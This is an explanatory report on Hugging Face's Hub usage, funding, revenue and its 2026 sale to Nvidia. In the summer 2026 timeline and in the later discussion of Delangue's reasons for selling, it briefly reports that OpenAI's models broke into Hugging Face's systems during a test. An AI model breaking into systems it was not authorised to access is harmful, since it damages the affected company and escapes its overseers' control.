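Even a correct licence often isn't open source in the usual sense, which rules out restrictions on what people use the software for. Delangue told Gil that Hugging Face had supported "responsible AI" licences, which let a model's developer prohibit particular uses, to discourage misuse. Many other models have no clear terms. In Longpre and colleagues' sample of popular models, the share of downloads that went to models without a documented licence rose from 17.3% in the period up to 2022 to 31.2% in 2025.

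### Who gets the downloads

Likes and downloads are only loosely related, and downloads are a better guide to how much a model is used. Longpre and colleagues studied the Hub's records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. This removed more than half of the 1.88 million models on the site but only 2.4% of the downloads. About 0.15% of the models, 2,875 in total, accounted for almost half of the downloads.

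To follow concentration over time, they used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to study competition:

concentration = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one developer's or country's share of downloads. A single developer with all the downloads would give a score of 1, while 100 developers with equal shares would give 0.01. Squaring gives large shares much more weight than small ones.

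Downloads were most concentrated before late 2022, when Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of them. Concentration fell after Stable Diffusion brought in thousands of hobbyists, then began to rise again in 2025 as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen gained users. Companies had 69% of downloads up to 2022 but 37% in 2025, while the share of individual users without a listed organisation rose from 17% to 39%.

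A second study looks only at language models. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 of the most prominent ones. The two studies count differently:

| | Longpre and colleagues | Lambert and Brand |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 851,000 of all kinds | About 1,500 language models |
| What counts as a download | At most one per user per day | Any request for a model's files |
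| Period for the shares below | August 2024 to August 2025, new models only | November 2023 to March 2026 |
| China | 17.1% | 56% (1.15 billion) |
| United States | 15.8% | 35% (723 million) |
| Largest publisher | lmstudio-community, 16.4% | Qwen, 942 million |

China leads in both, but by very different margins. Longpre and colleagues put individual users and international online groups in separate categories, which together have 57.6% of downloads. Many of these users and groups publish adapted versions of Chinese or American models, so the narrow gap between the two countries partly depends on whether downloads of those versions count toward the original model's country.

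The largest publisher in Longpre and colleagues' ranking is lmstudio-community, a group that mostly converts other developers' models to run on ordinary computers. Its files were downloaded more than DeepSeek's (9.6%) or Qwen's (4.6%). Such groups strongly influence which models people can conveniently run at home.

Qwen's lead in the other study comes largely from small models. In February 2026, six Qwen 3 models with up to 8 billion weights had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral and three Chinese laboratories combined. Small models are convenient for experiments and automated tests, which can download the same files repeatedly, while a large company may download a model once and run it for millions of customers.

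Lambert and Brand therefore also looked at OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. Chinese models' share of the text that open models processed there rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months. But in January 2026 the leaders were DeepSeek and Xiaomi, not Qwen. Longpre and colleagues distrust OpenRouter as a measure because its customers and choice of models are limited.

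Research papers provide a check independent of both sites. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that 44% of scientific papers using a single model family in 2026 used an open-weight one, and half of those used Qwen. Google's Gemma appeared in 1.9% of the single-family papers and OpenAI's open-weight models in 0.7%. China's lead in open-weight language models is well supported, though its exact size depends on the measure.

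### How hard is it to leave?

*Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023) described the Hub as "slowly but surely" becoming the GitHub of machine-learning models. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) called it a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy, because so many laboratories and universities distributed their work there. A rule Hugging Face adopts can affect most people who publish open models.

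An individual publisher can leave the Hub more easily than a busy software project can leave GitHub. A software project may have thousands of bug reports and unfinished proposals on the site, along with automated tests that depend on it. A finished model is mainly a set of files, and its developer can put the same files on another site, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope. But the developer would lose the audience, the links from derived models and the convenience of software that looks on the Hub by default.

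Users depend on the Hub even less once they have downloaded a model. The garden centre's email sorter runs from files on its own disk, so the programmer wouldn't notice the Hub was offline until she wanted a new model.

For these users, the Hub is more like PyPI, the public catalogue of Python software, than GitHub. Programmers install a finished package from PyPI by typing its name, usually without reading the code or proposing changes to it, and most people use models from the Hub in the same way. The GitHub comparison is more helpful to people who publish models, because they can expect a profile, a version history and comments from strangers on both sites. It is misleading if they also expect to correct a model line by line, or assume that everything on the Hub is open source.

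## Who funded Hugging Face, and how does it earn money?

Most people who use the Hub pay nothing, and for years investors covered most of the cost. Between 2017 and 2023 they put $395.2 million into Hugging Face. The company began charging customers in the autumn of 2020, and by August 2026 its sales were running at about $150 million a year, mostly to businesses.

### The six funding rounds

In a funding round, a company creates new shares and sells them to investors. The price of one share implies a value for the whole company:

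valuation = price per share × number of shares, including the new ones

In August 2023 investors put $235 million into Hugging Face at a valuation of $4.5 billion, according to AIwire's *‘Every Tech Company Will Be an AI Company’* (2023). Together they bought 5.2% of the company ($235 million divided by $4.5 billion).

The table relies on reports from the time of each round. For the 2022 round, Changelog's *Hugging Face raised $100 million for open/collaborative machine learning* quotes the company's announcement of its plans for the money.

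| Date | Amount | Lead investor | Valuation | Stated purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | $1.2 million | None named; Betaworks, SV Angel and Kevin Durant took part | – | A "fun and emotional" AI | Product Hunt |
| May 2018 | $4 million | A.Capital | – | Developing the chatbot's technology | AlleyWatch, Alworth |
| December 2019 | $15 million | Lux Capital | – | More staff and open-source language software | VentureBeat |
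| March 2021 | $40 million | Addition | – | Tripling work on the open-source community; an alternative to the big cloud companies | VentureBeat |
| May 2022 | $100 million | Lux Capital | $2 billion | Research, open-source software, products and "responsible democratization of AI" | SiliconANGLE, Changelog |
| August 2023 | $235 million | Salesforce Ventures | $4.5 billion | More staff and technology | AIwire |

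The amounts add up to the $395.2 million total that Contrary Research gives. Running totals published at the time also match, with one exception. In 2018 AlleyWatch put the total at $5.3 million, although the first two rounds come to $5.2 million. After the $15 million round, the site gave a total of $20.2 million, which means $5.2 million was right.

Hugging Face raised about 85% of its funding in the last two rounds, which reduced the existing owners' stakes only slightly. If the $2 billion valuation in 2022 included the new money, investors bought 5% of the company that year and 5.2% the next. The earlier shareholders kept about 90% of their previous stakes (0.95 × 0.948), ignoring any shares the company gave to employees.

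### From an app to a platform

The first two rounds paid for a consumer app. Ronny Conway of A.Capital, who led the 2018 round, had been an early investor in Instagram. Delangue called his backers "consumer investors" in an interview with AlleyWatch. His goal for the following six months was to make the chatbot the most-used conversational AI in the United States.

By December 2019 investors were backing Hugging Face for its language library, Transformers. The company had 15 employees and no revenue, as Delangue acknowledged in AlleyWatch's *Hugging Face Raises $15M For its Open-Source Natural Language Processing Platform*. But programmers had installed the library more than a million times, and he described the competition among investors as fierce. He chose Lux over better-known Silicon Valley firms partly because it had people in New York. The smaller investors included Greg Brockman,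 a co-founder of OpenAI.

In *Our Investment in Hugging Face*, Brandon Reeves of Lux Capital argued that the market for language software should be larger than the one for computer vision, because nearly all professions work with text and few work with images. He expected Hugging Face to become the standard tool that every developer would use for language. He didn't explain how the company would make money from free software.

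Delangue told VentureBeat that the big technology companies' paid language services were inflexible and out of date, while the research code they gave away was hard to use and poorly maintained. Google had last released an update to its BERT code in May, and only 27 people had contributed to it, compared with 200 for Hugging Face's project.

The March 2021 round was the first to fund a platform. Users had shared thousands of models by then, and Delangue wanted to expand from language into areas like computer vision. He told VentureBeat the money would help Hugging Face act as a "counter-power" to the cloud companies' AI services. He also said that large technology companies had shown interest in buying the company, but that he thought independent companies were good for the field.

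A year later investors committed $100 million in a single week, according to VentureBeat. The path from free models to paid hosting attracted Sequoia Capital, which joined the round. Sequoia's *Partnering with Hugging Face* said that customers could easily go from having data to having a working model. It counted more than 50,000 public models, while Hugging Face's announcement gave a total of 100,000, which probably includes private models.

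Delangue told Forbes in 2022 that he wanted Hugging Face to be the first company to list on the stock market with an emoji instead of a three-letter ticker, according to Contrary Research. The same profile cites the view of Reeves, who sat on the board for Lux and so had good reason to be optimistic, that the company could be worth $50 billion to $100 billion. The lower figure is almost four times the $12.9 billion Nvidia agreed to pay.

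### Why competitors invested together in 2023

The investment arm of Salesforce, a business software company, led the last round. The other investors AIwire names are Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Qualcomm, Google, Amazon, IBM and Sound Ventures, the actor Ashton Kutcher's investment firm. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2023) says it advised Nvidia on the investment.

Several of these companies compete directly. Nvidia, AMD and Intel all sell AI chips, and Amazon and Google design their own chips while also renting out computers that contain Nvidia's. But each could gain from a closer relationship with Hugging Face.

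Chip makers probably invested mainly because of Hugging Face's software. Customers are unlikely to buy a new chip if popular models run badly on it. Hugging Face's Optimum library adapts Transformers models to particular hardware, with separate packages for different manufacturers. Contrary Research lists support for Nvidia's software, Intel's Gaudi chips and Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia. With Optimum, a programmer can move a model to an Intel chip without rewriting it from scratch, which makes the chip easier for Intel to sell. If Nvidia had been the only chip company to invest, its competitors might have worried that Hugging Face's engineers would spend less time supporting their chips.

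The cloud companies Amazon, Google and IBM had a different reason to invest. They all rent out computers that can run models from the Hub. Amazon had already partnered with Hugging Face in February 2023, six months before the round, and IBM had published more than 200 models and datasets on the Hub.

Taking money from all of them also suited Hugging Face. Nine named investors shared a stake of 5.2%. The split isn't public, but even the whole stake would have been far too small to control the company. When Delangue talked of a "counter-power" two years earlier, he had in mind the kind of cloud services that Google and Amazon sold. Taking their money could have cast doubt on his promise of independence, but they bought only small stakes. The company was warier of a single large investor, and in 2025 it reportedly refused $500 million from Nvidia partly for that reason.

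### What Hugging Face sells

The free Hub attracts users, and Hugging Face charges for privacy, control, computing power and help. The prices in the table come from Contrary Research, The Next Web and *Hugging Face*, a profile by Sacra, which researches private companies.

| Product | What the customer gets | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Pro account | More storage, a viewer for private datasets and $2 of computing credit a month | $9 a month |
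| Team account | Single sign-on, audit logs and control over who can see what | From $20 per user a month |
| Enterprise contract | A private version of the Hub, extra security and sometimes custom models | By agreement |
| Inference Endpoints | A rented machine that keeps a chosen model running | $0.033 to about $80 an hour |
| Robots | Machines from a simple arm to a humanoid | $100 to $70,000 |

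Hugging Face's first subscription cost $9 a month, the same as today's. In 2021 it let a user upload up to five private models, according to Slator's *Hugging Face Raises USD 40m for Natural Language Processing Platform* (2021). Hugging Face later made private models free, and the subscription now buys other extras. GitHub, by contrast, originally charged for private repositories and made public ones free, according to Sacra.

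**Hosted computing.** If the garden centre's owner didn't want to run the email sorter on her own machine, she could rent the cheapest Inference Endpoint for $0.033 an hour, or about $289 for a year of continuous use. A company with a much larger model might need a group of eight Nvidia H100 chips, which costs $80 an hour. A year of continuous use would cost about $700,000, roughly what 6,500 Pro subscribers pay in a year.

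Two other services connect customers with computers that Hugging Face may not own. Inference Providers sends a user's request to an outside company, such as Together AI, and puts the charge on the user's Hugging Face bill. Sacra writes that Hugging Face adds no markup, so the service is probably more useful for keeping developers on the site than for making a profit. Training Cluster as a Service, a joint product with Nvidia, rents customers large groups of GPUs for as long as they need to train a model.

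Hugging Face now also sells storage on the system it runs for the Hub. In June 2026 Arcee, an American AI laboratory, moved its files there from Amazon's S3 service in a deal worth several million dollars, according to The Next Web. Hugging Face therefore competes with Amazon, which is also its investor and partner.

**Cloud partnerships.** The 2023 agreement with Amazon made Hugging Face's products available to Amazon's cloud customers. Microsoft offers more than 10,000 models from the Hub in its Azure AI Foundry service. Customers pay Microsoft to run these models on its computers, and Hugging Face earns a referral fee. Sacra names Amazon and Microsoft as sources of these fees but doesn't estimate how much Hugging Face earns from them.

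**Support.** Companies can also pay Hugging Face's engineers for advice. Its first paid work, helping businesses build custom models, was similar. Consulting brings in money quickly, but each new project takes more of the engineers' time. Hugging Face can sell more subscriptions and rent out more computers without hiring at the same rate, which helps explain why it has been moving away from consulting.

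**Robots.** Hugging Face bought the French company Pollen Robotics in April 2025. Wolf told The Next Web that robots cost too much for ordinary software developers to experiment with. The range now runs from a robotic arm at about $100 to Reachy 2, a $70,000 humanoid for laboratories. In August 2026 Wolf introduced Microduck, a 25-centimetre walking robot that costs $399. Orders soon passed $2.6 million, or about 6,500 robots.

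The robots get a lot of attention relative to their share of sales. The Next Web reported that the company was on track to sell 20,000 small robots in 2026. Even if all of them sold at $449, the price of the more expensive Reachy Mini, they would bring in about $9 million, or 6% of $150 million. They may also help the Hub, because owners record data from their robots and share it. Robotics datasets on the site grew from 1,145 in 2024 to 26,991 in 2025, according to Sacra.

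### How many users pay

Only a small minority of companies on the Hub seem to pay. Hugging Face reported more than 2,000 paying enterprise customers in June 2025, according to Contrary Research, up from just over 100 in March 2021. That would be about 1% of the 200,000 companies that Huang counted in September 2026. The real share may be higher, since Hugging Face probably gained customers in the 15 months between the two figures.

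Contrary Research's own count of 50,000 organisations would put the share at 4%, while Sacra's count of 500,000 would put it at 0.4%. The counts differ so much that the two firms must define an organisation differently. A university club and a multinational bank can both open an organisation account for free. Sacra also reports that more than 30% of America's 500 largest companies have verified accounts, but verification only confirms who owns an account.

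The number of individual subscribers isn't public, but they can't account for most of the revenue. At $108 a year each, it would take almost 1.4 million Pro subscribers, nearly 8% of the 18 million users, to bring in $150 million. Sacra writes that most of the revenue has come from managed versions of the platform for large companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. Nvidia was thus already a customer before it agreed to buy Hugging Face.

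### Revenue by year

Hugging Face is a private company and doesn't publish full accounts. Outside estimates differ by more than a factor of two:

| Period | Sacra | Contrary Research |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | $10 million |
| 2022 | – | $15 million |
| August 2023 | $30 million | – |
| End of 2023 | $35 million | $70 million |
| End of 2024 | $53 million | $130 million |
| End of 2025 | $81 million | – |
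| June 2026 | $100 million | – |
| August 2026 | $150 million | – |

Contrary Research gives its figures by year, so the rows for the end of 2023 and 2024 are approximate in its case.

Sacra's revenue estimates are more believable than Contrary Research's. While the 2023 round was under way, The Information, a technology news site, reported that investors were paying more than 100 times annualised revenue. At the final valuation of $4.5 billion, that would put revenue below $45 million. Sacra's estimate of $30 million to $35 million fits, but Contrary Research's $70 million would give a multiple of only 64. Contrary Research's estimate of $130 million for 2024 is also hard to believe, because revenue would then have had to fall by almost a quarter to reach $100 million in June 2026, while the platform was growing quickly.

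Sacra and The Information agree, but Sacra may have used the same reporting, so it may not be independent confirmation. AIwire took its figure of "more than $30 million" from The Information.

**Annualised revenue** is a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12. An annualised $150 million means Hugging Face took in about $12.5 million in a month, not that it had sold $150 million of services over the previous year. In June the monthly figure would have been about $8.3 million. Sales rose by half in two months, about as much as they had grown in each of the two previous years.

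Such a jump can reflect lasting growth or a single large order. Suppose a laboratory rented 500 GPUs for 30 days at $10 an hour each, the price per chip of the largest Inference Endpoint. It would pay $3.6 million, which, multiplied by 12, would add $43 million to annualised revenue even if the laboratory never rented again. There is no evidence that this happened, and a big customer would probably negotiate a lower price. Sacra calls the $150 million "recurring", which should exclude one-off sales, but *Nvidia’s $13 billion Hugging Face bet reveals Jensen Huang’s vision* (Estrada, 2026) calls it only "annualized". Without the company's accounts, it's hard to tell how much of the summer's growth will last.

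### Profit, cash and the 2025 layoffs

In March 2021 a spokesperson told VentureBeat that Hugging Face had been "cash-positive" so far that year, meaning it had taken in more money than it spent. It had about 30 employees and had been charging customers for only six months.

A company can be cash-positive without making a profit. If a customer pays $12,000 in January for a year's service, the company receives all the money at once but earns it at $1,000 a month, and still has to provide the service through December. A few such payments can make a company's finances look very healthy for two months.

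The company then raised another $335 million and hired quickly, reaching 170 employees by August 2023. In August 2026 it was "nearing profitability" (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia agrees to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, reports*), so it was presumably still making a loss more than five years after the cash-positive months. Investors had given it the money to expand, so a loss wasn't necessarily a sign of trouble.

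Neither statement includes how much of the $395.2 million was left. A company close to profitability uses up its savings slowly, so it's unlikely that a lack of money forced Hugging Face to sell. But the size of its past losses isn't public, so this is an inference.

In February 2025 Hugging Face laid off about 4% of its staff. These were probably the roughly ten jobs that Sacra says it cut from its consulting service, the Expert Support Program. Ten jobs would be 4% of a workforce of 250, the number of employees The Next Web gives for 2026. The cuts seem more likely to be part of the move from consulting to subscriptions and computing than a response to a financial emergency.

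Outsiders can't easily judge Hugging Face's profit margin from sales alone. A $20 subscription costs little to provide once the software exists, but an hour on eight H100 chips costs much more because somebody has to buy the chips and pay for electricity. If computing makes up a growing part of the $150 million, profit could grow more slowly than revenue. Free users also add costs, since Hugging Face stores and sends out their files.

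### What 86 times revenue means

Investors often compare companies by dividing the price by annual revenue. For the sale to Nvidia, the calculation is:

$12.93 billion / $150 million ≈ 86

The full price includes up to $1 billion in retention awards, which are shares for employees who stay after the takeover. Without them, the price of the existing company is about $11.9 billion, a multiple of 79.

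| Date | Price or valuation | Revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | $2 billion | $15 million | 133 |
| August 2023 | $4.5 billion | $30 million | 150 |
| September 2026, full price | $12.93 billion | $150 million | 86 |
| September 2026, without retention awards | $11.9 billion | $150 million | 79 |

The 2022 multiple is the least certain because it depends on Contrary Research's estimate. If that estimate is too high, as the one for 2023 seems to be, investors paid an even higher multiple.

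Nvidia agreed to pay nearly three times Hugging Face's 2023 valuation, but revenue had grown fivefold, so the price was a lower multiple of revenue. That multiple depends heavily on which month's revenue is used. It would be 129 with June's annualised revenue of $100 million, and 160 with the figure for the end of 2025. Relative to revenue, Nvidia's price looks cheaper than the 2023 round mainly because of two very good months in the summer of 2026.

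All of these multiples are very high. If revenue stayed at $150 million and Hugging Face had no costs, Nvidia would need 86 years to earn back the full price. If a fifth of that revenue were profit, it would need about 430 years. A buyer who pays this much expects either rapid growth or benefits that don't appear in Hugging Face's own revenue.

Growth alone could justify a good part of the price. If revenue grew 50% a year, roughly the rate Sacra estimates for 2024 and 2025, it would reach $1.3 billion in the sixth year, about a tenth of the purchase price. But few companies grow that fast for that long, and Nvidia would still have to wait for the profits.

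Estrada concludes that Nvidia values the company more for its position in open-source AI than for its current business. The analyst Dan Ives told her that "there is a scarcity in the Hugging Face asset". In other words, Hugging Face is the main platform for open models, and a buyer can't get a cheaper competitor of the same size.

Nvidia also has little need for Hugging Face's revenue. Its own sales were $96.2 billion in its latest quarter, according to The Next Web. At that rate, it takes less than three and a half hours to match Hugging Face's annual revenue and about 12 days to match the purchase price. If owning the Hub increased Nvidia's chip sales by even 1%, the gain would be many times larger than Hugging Face's total revenue.

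### The people who make the models

Much of the Hub's value comes from people who don't work for Hugging Face. Eric Hartford, who created Dolphin, complained to Forlini on the day of the announcement that the company had never found a way for developers like him to earn money from their work. "If I got a dollar for every download of Dolphin I'd be rich," he said.

Forlini's article includes no reply from Hugging Face to this complaint. The company offers developers free hosting and an audience. A small team can put a model in front of millions of programmers without paying for storage or advertising, and can later charge for a hosted version, as Sacra points out. This may be worth more than a small payment to a laboratory that wants customers or a student who wants a job, but it does less for someone who has a popular model and nothing else to sell.

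Hartford's complaint is strongest where Hugging Face earns money from a particular model. When a customer rents an Inference Endpoint to run a volunteer's model, the customer pays for the computer and the volunteer gets nothing. The volunteer also gets nothing when a customer runs the model on Microsoft's cloud and Hugging Face collects a referral fee. Most of these developers chose a licence that lets anyone use their work commercially, but they can still think the platform should share some of its income.

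Charging a dollar per download would be hard to implement. Automated tests that download the same model repeatedly would be charged each time, and many users would switch to a free model. The company would also have to decide whom to pay. The garden centre's email sorter is a fine-tuned version of Google's BERT, so Google could reasonably claim part of any payment, and so could the people who wrote the text used to train BERT.

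Sharing Hugging Face's revenue would be simpler, but most developers would get very little. If the company divided its $150 million in annual revenue equally among 3 million models, each would get $50 per year, and that is before paying for staff or servers. Paying by popularity would help a few developers much more. If half of the revenue went to the 2,875 models that had almost half of the downloads in Longpre and colleagues' study, each would get about $26,000 on average. But many of the most popular models come from companies such as Google and Alibaba, which need the money far less than independent developers do.

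## Why did Hugging Face refuse Nvidia's money in 2025 and agree to a sale in 2026?

Hugging Face reportedly turned down $500 million from Nvidia in late 2025 because it didn't want one dominant investor. Less than a year later, it agreed to sell Nvidia the whole company. Clément Delangue says he approached Jensen Huang because open-source AI needed more resources. His explanation is plausible but incomplete, since Hugging Face had recently refused a large sum of money. Other bidders appeared in the summer of 2026, which probably explains part of the change.

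### Business ties since 2018

Nvidia's blog featured Hugging Face's chatbot in 2018. The start-up belonged to Inception, Nvidia's programme for young AI companies, which offers technical help and discounts without taking shares. In 2020 Nvidia's podcast covered the Transformers library.

Nvidia became a shareholder in the August 2023 funding round, which raised $235 million in total. Euronews (2026) wrongly attributes the whole amount to Nvidia. If the nine investors named at the time had split the round equally, Nvidia would have paid about $26 million for 0.6% of the company.

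The two companies also did business together. Nolan points out that Hugging Face uses Nvidia GPUs to run its paid hosting services. In an undated post on the Hub, Delangue welcomed Nvidia as a paying customer with almost 2,000 employees on the platform. By September 2026, according to Huang, Nvidia had published more than 500 models and 250 datasets there.

### The offer of late 2025

In January 2026, the Financial Times reported Nvidia's $500 million offer, according to The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Raises Bet on Open-Source AI With $13B Hugging Face Deal*. The newspaper cited people familiar with the proposal, which valued Hugging Face at $7 billion. Hugging Face wouldn't discuss the offer but said it did not want a single dominant investor that could sway its decisions. Nvidia declined to comment, according to OODA Loop's *Why AI start-up Hugging Face turned down a $500mn Nvidia deal*.

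If the $7 billion included the new money, Nvidia would have bought 7.1% of the company, too little to outvote the other shareholders. But it would have become the largest minority shareholder, according to the Financial Times report that Forlini cites. The offer was larger than the $395.2 million that Hugging Face had ever raised. If the founders had accepted, Nvidia would have supplied at least 56% of all the money ever invested in the company.

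An investor of that size can influence a company without a majority of the votes. Hugging Face would have had good reason to keep Nvidia happy before its next funding round. AMD and Intel might also have trusted Hugging Face less.

Delangue did not confirm the offer when he briefed reporters on the day the sale was announced. He said reports about Hugging Face's fundraising could be "quite far from reality", since the company never comments on it publicly. He didn't identify a mistake, so this was not a clear denial. The company's statement about dominant investors makes the refusal believable, but the exact figures still depend on anonymous sources.

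The Next Web's *Nvidia is reportedly in talks to buy Hugging Face for $12.9bn* attributes the refusal to concerns about governance rather than price. The company presented it that way, but price may also have mattered. The proposed valuation was 56% higher than the 2023 valuation, while Sacra estimates that revenue had grown by about 170%. The founders could reasonably have thought that Nvidia was offering too little.

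### Summer 2026 by date

- **July:** OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test.
- **July:** Nvidia signed "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", an open letter that Huang had co-written. Delangue signed too. The letter urged the US government to support open models at a time when their developers feared new restrictions. The Nvidia blog on which Huang announced the purchase counts more than 200 signatories. Nolan mentions only "more than twenty other companies", perhaps from an earlier list.
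- **Probably August:** Delangue approached Huang about a deal. He told CNBC only that it happened over the summer. The channel reported that talks had begun a few weeks before the announcement, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026).
- **22–24 August:** Business Insider reported that Hugging Face was fielding takeover interest. Nolan dates the report to the weekend and SiliconANGLE to the Monday. Salesforce was reportedly among the companies that wanted to buy.
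- **26 August:** Nvidia held its quarterly earnings call. That evening The Information reported, citing one person with knowledge of the agreement, that Nvidia had agreed to pay $12.9 billion.
- **2 September:** Nvidia and Hugging Face made their agreement.
- **3 September:** Huang's blog post appeared just before 8 a.m. New York time. Nvidia filed its official notice about four minutes later, and both chief executives explained the deal on CNBC that morning.

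The date of 2 September for the agreement comes from Nvidia's own filing, which The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* summarises. The filing's main document also has that date in its file name. Some accounts give August because they follow The Information, but Business Insider had reported that the talks had not yet produced a signed agreement and could still fail. Fortune could not verify either report.

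The Information still had a good source. The price it reported a week before the agreement was correct to the nearest $100 million, so the two companies had probably settled the main terms by then and were finishing the contract.

### What Nvidia agreed to pay

American companies listed on the stock market use a form called an 8-K to report important events to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator. secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B* (2026) summarises Nvidia's 8-K of 3 September. These are the main terms:

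| Term | Detail |
|---|---|
| Payment to Hugging Face's stockholders | About $11.9 billion |
| Retention awards | Up to about $1.0 billion in shares for employees who join Nvidia |
| Expected completion | First half of 2027 |
| Conditions | Regulatory approvals and the usual closing conditions |

The two amounts add up to the $12.93 billion in Huang's announcement. secwatch.observer describes the payment to stockholders as cash, but software writes its summaries, and The Energy Mag doesn't specify the form of payment.

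Some of the money will go to Nvidia's competitors. AMD, Intel and Qualcomm bought shares in 2023, according to SiliconANGLE. The $11.9 billion is 2.6 times the valuation at which they invested, so an investor who put in $10 million would get about $26 million, or somewhat less if Hugging Face has issued more shares since.

The retention awards are large for such a small company. Estimates of its staff range from 250 to 655, so the awards average between $1.5 million and $4 million per person, although the founders and senior engineers may get much more than others. The whole team, including all three founders, is due to join Nvidia. Acquirers pay for retention when they fear that people they need will leave, and Hugging Face's libraries depend on engineers whom other AI companies would like to hire.

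Nvidia also warned investors in the filing that governments could restrict open-source models, which could damage the platform. Huang and Delangue had campaigned against such restrictions in July.

Huang was Nvidia's chief executive until 11 November 2026, according to Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), and Colette Kress, the finance chief, is now interim chief executive. The Hugging Face agreement has outlasted his tenure, and Nvidia still listed it in its results on 17 November. Hess (2026) reports in *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* that the US Justice Department is reviewing the purchase.

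### Why Delangue says he sold

Delangue told CNBC that Hugging Face and open-source AI had reached a turning point and "needed more, more resources, more scale, more visibility", according to The Daily Upside. He told reporters that the company had always turned down offers, but that in the summer of 2026 "the planets aligned" and his confidence in Nvidia grew.

The July break-in seems to have influenced Delangue. The Daily Upside writes that Hugging Face defended itself with open models, and did so before deciding to seek more resources. Artificial Studio's *Nvidia bought Hugging Face and promised not to touch it* (2026) adds that the company used Nvidia's version of a Chinese open model because closed models couldn't be used for the job. Artificial Studio sells AI tools, so it is a weaker source than a news organisation, but its account, if accurate, would help explain why Delangue came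 to see Nvidia as an ally. He argued on CNBC that the incident strengthened the case for open models, because defenders need access to powerful AI too.

His main goal is to go from 18 million users to 100 million "AI builders" in the next few years. Hugging Face had 13 million users in late 2025, so it grew 38% in about nine months. At that rate it would reach 100 million in about four years without help. But growth usually slows as a platform gets bigger, and the remaining users may be harder to attract than professional programmers. Nvidia's support could matter a great deal, but the target alone doesn't show that Hugging Face had to sell.

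If Hugging Face needed resources, as Delangue says, it is harder to explain why it had refused $500 million only months earlier. It was also close to making a profit, and it could probably have raised money from a group of investors, as it did in 2023. Delangue may have wanted more from Nvidia than cash. Huang promises engineers, infrastructure and worldwide sales reach, which a minority shareholder has less reason to provide on such a scale. A minority investment would also have made other chip makers suspicious of Hugging Face without giving it the full benefit of Nvidia's support.

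This reasoning makes the two decisions easier to understand, but they are still inconsistent. Hugging Face worried that a shareholder with 7% could sway its decisions, and it will now have an owner with 100%. To keep the platform open, Delangue now relies on Nvidia's promise, when previously he could rely on having no dominant shareholder.

### Why Nvidia wanted to buy

Nvidia's largest customers are designing their own chips, so it needs buyers who can't. Its results for the three months to 25 October 2026, which secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) breaks down, show how much it depends on the first group:

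| Data-centre customers | Revenue | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale (the biggest cloud and internet companies) | $60.1 billion | About 71% |
| AI clouds, industry and other businesses | $47.5 billion | 195% |
| Total | $107.6 billion | 110% |

The 71% is calculated from the other figures. The biggest companies still accounted for 56% of data-centre sales, but sales to other customers nearly tripled. Those customers include hospitals, banks and manufacturers that run open models. They also include specialised cloud companies, some of which rent their GPUs to developers of closed models, so the table doesn't measure how much of Nvidia's business comes from open models.

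Analysts told The Daily Upside that another reason is that cheaper open models can shift spending from the companies that develop closed models to hardware. Suppose a business pays the developer of a closed model $100 for work that requires $40 of computing. If an open model does the same work with the same computing, the business saves $60 and can spend some of it on running the model more often. Nvidia may then sell more chips, and the closed model's developer has less money to develop its own.

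Nvidia's interests are more mixed than this example suggests. Kress said in August that Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in AI laboratories developing advanced models, according to Estrada. If open models took many of those laboratories' customers, these investments could lose value. Owning Hugging Face lets Nvidia profit whichever kind of model people choose.

Nolan suggests that Nvidia could put the platform to a more immediate use by filling idle cloud capacity. Nvidia has guaranteed computing deals for some of its customers, which can leave it responsible for capacity that nobody uses. Hugging Face rents computing to developers and could offer them some of that capacity. The purchase would also bring Nvidia back into the cloud business, which it had reportedly scaled back about a year earlier.

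Axios points out that Nvidia could also see which models are becoming popular and which datasets customers download. Download totals on the Hub are public, but the owner has more detailed records. Nvidia could use them to decide which new types of model its next chips and software should run well, years before the chips go on sale.

Nvidia could easily afford the price. In the three months to 25 October it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, more than twice what Hugging Face cost. The deal is still Nvidia's second largest, after the roughly $20 billion it agreed to pay in December 2025 for the technology and staff of the chip start-up Groq. Huang told CNBC that Hugging Face was "worth every penny" (Holloway, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Huang Defends $12.9bn Hugging Face Acquisition on CNBC*).

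### Did the price change the founders' minds?

The stockholders will get 70% more than the $7 billion at which Nvidia reportedly valued the company in 2025. The sale also pays the owners directly, whereas an investment of $500 million in new shares would have gone to Hugging Face to spend and made the founders richer only on paper.

However, Nvidia's valuation of Hugging Face hardly changed relative to revenue. By Sacra's estimates, $7 billion was about 86 times annualised revenue at the end of 2025, and the full price in 2026 was the same multiple. Nvidia offered more mainly because Hugging Face had grown.

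The $11.9 billion surely mattered to Hugging Face's owners, but there is no public evidence that the company had been holding out for a particular price. Delangue has mentioned earlier takeover offers but not their value, so it's impossible to tell whether this was simply the first one that was high enough.

### Did the break-in bring in buyers?

Forlini suspects that the July incident made Hugging Face better known and helped attract a big offer. Revenue did jump that summer, and Huxiu writes that the incident drew attention to the risks of closed models and increased demand for open ones. But neither company has published sales figures that connect the growth to the break-in. Nvidia also already knew Hugging Face, as a shareholder and customer that had reportedly tried to invest $500 million the year before.

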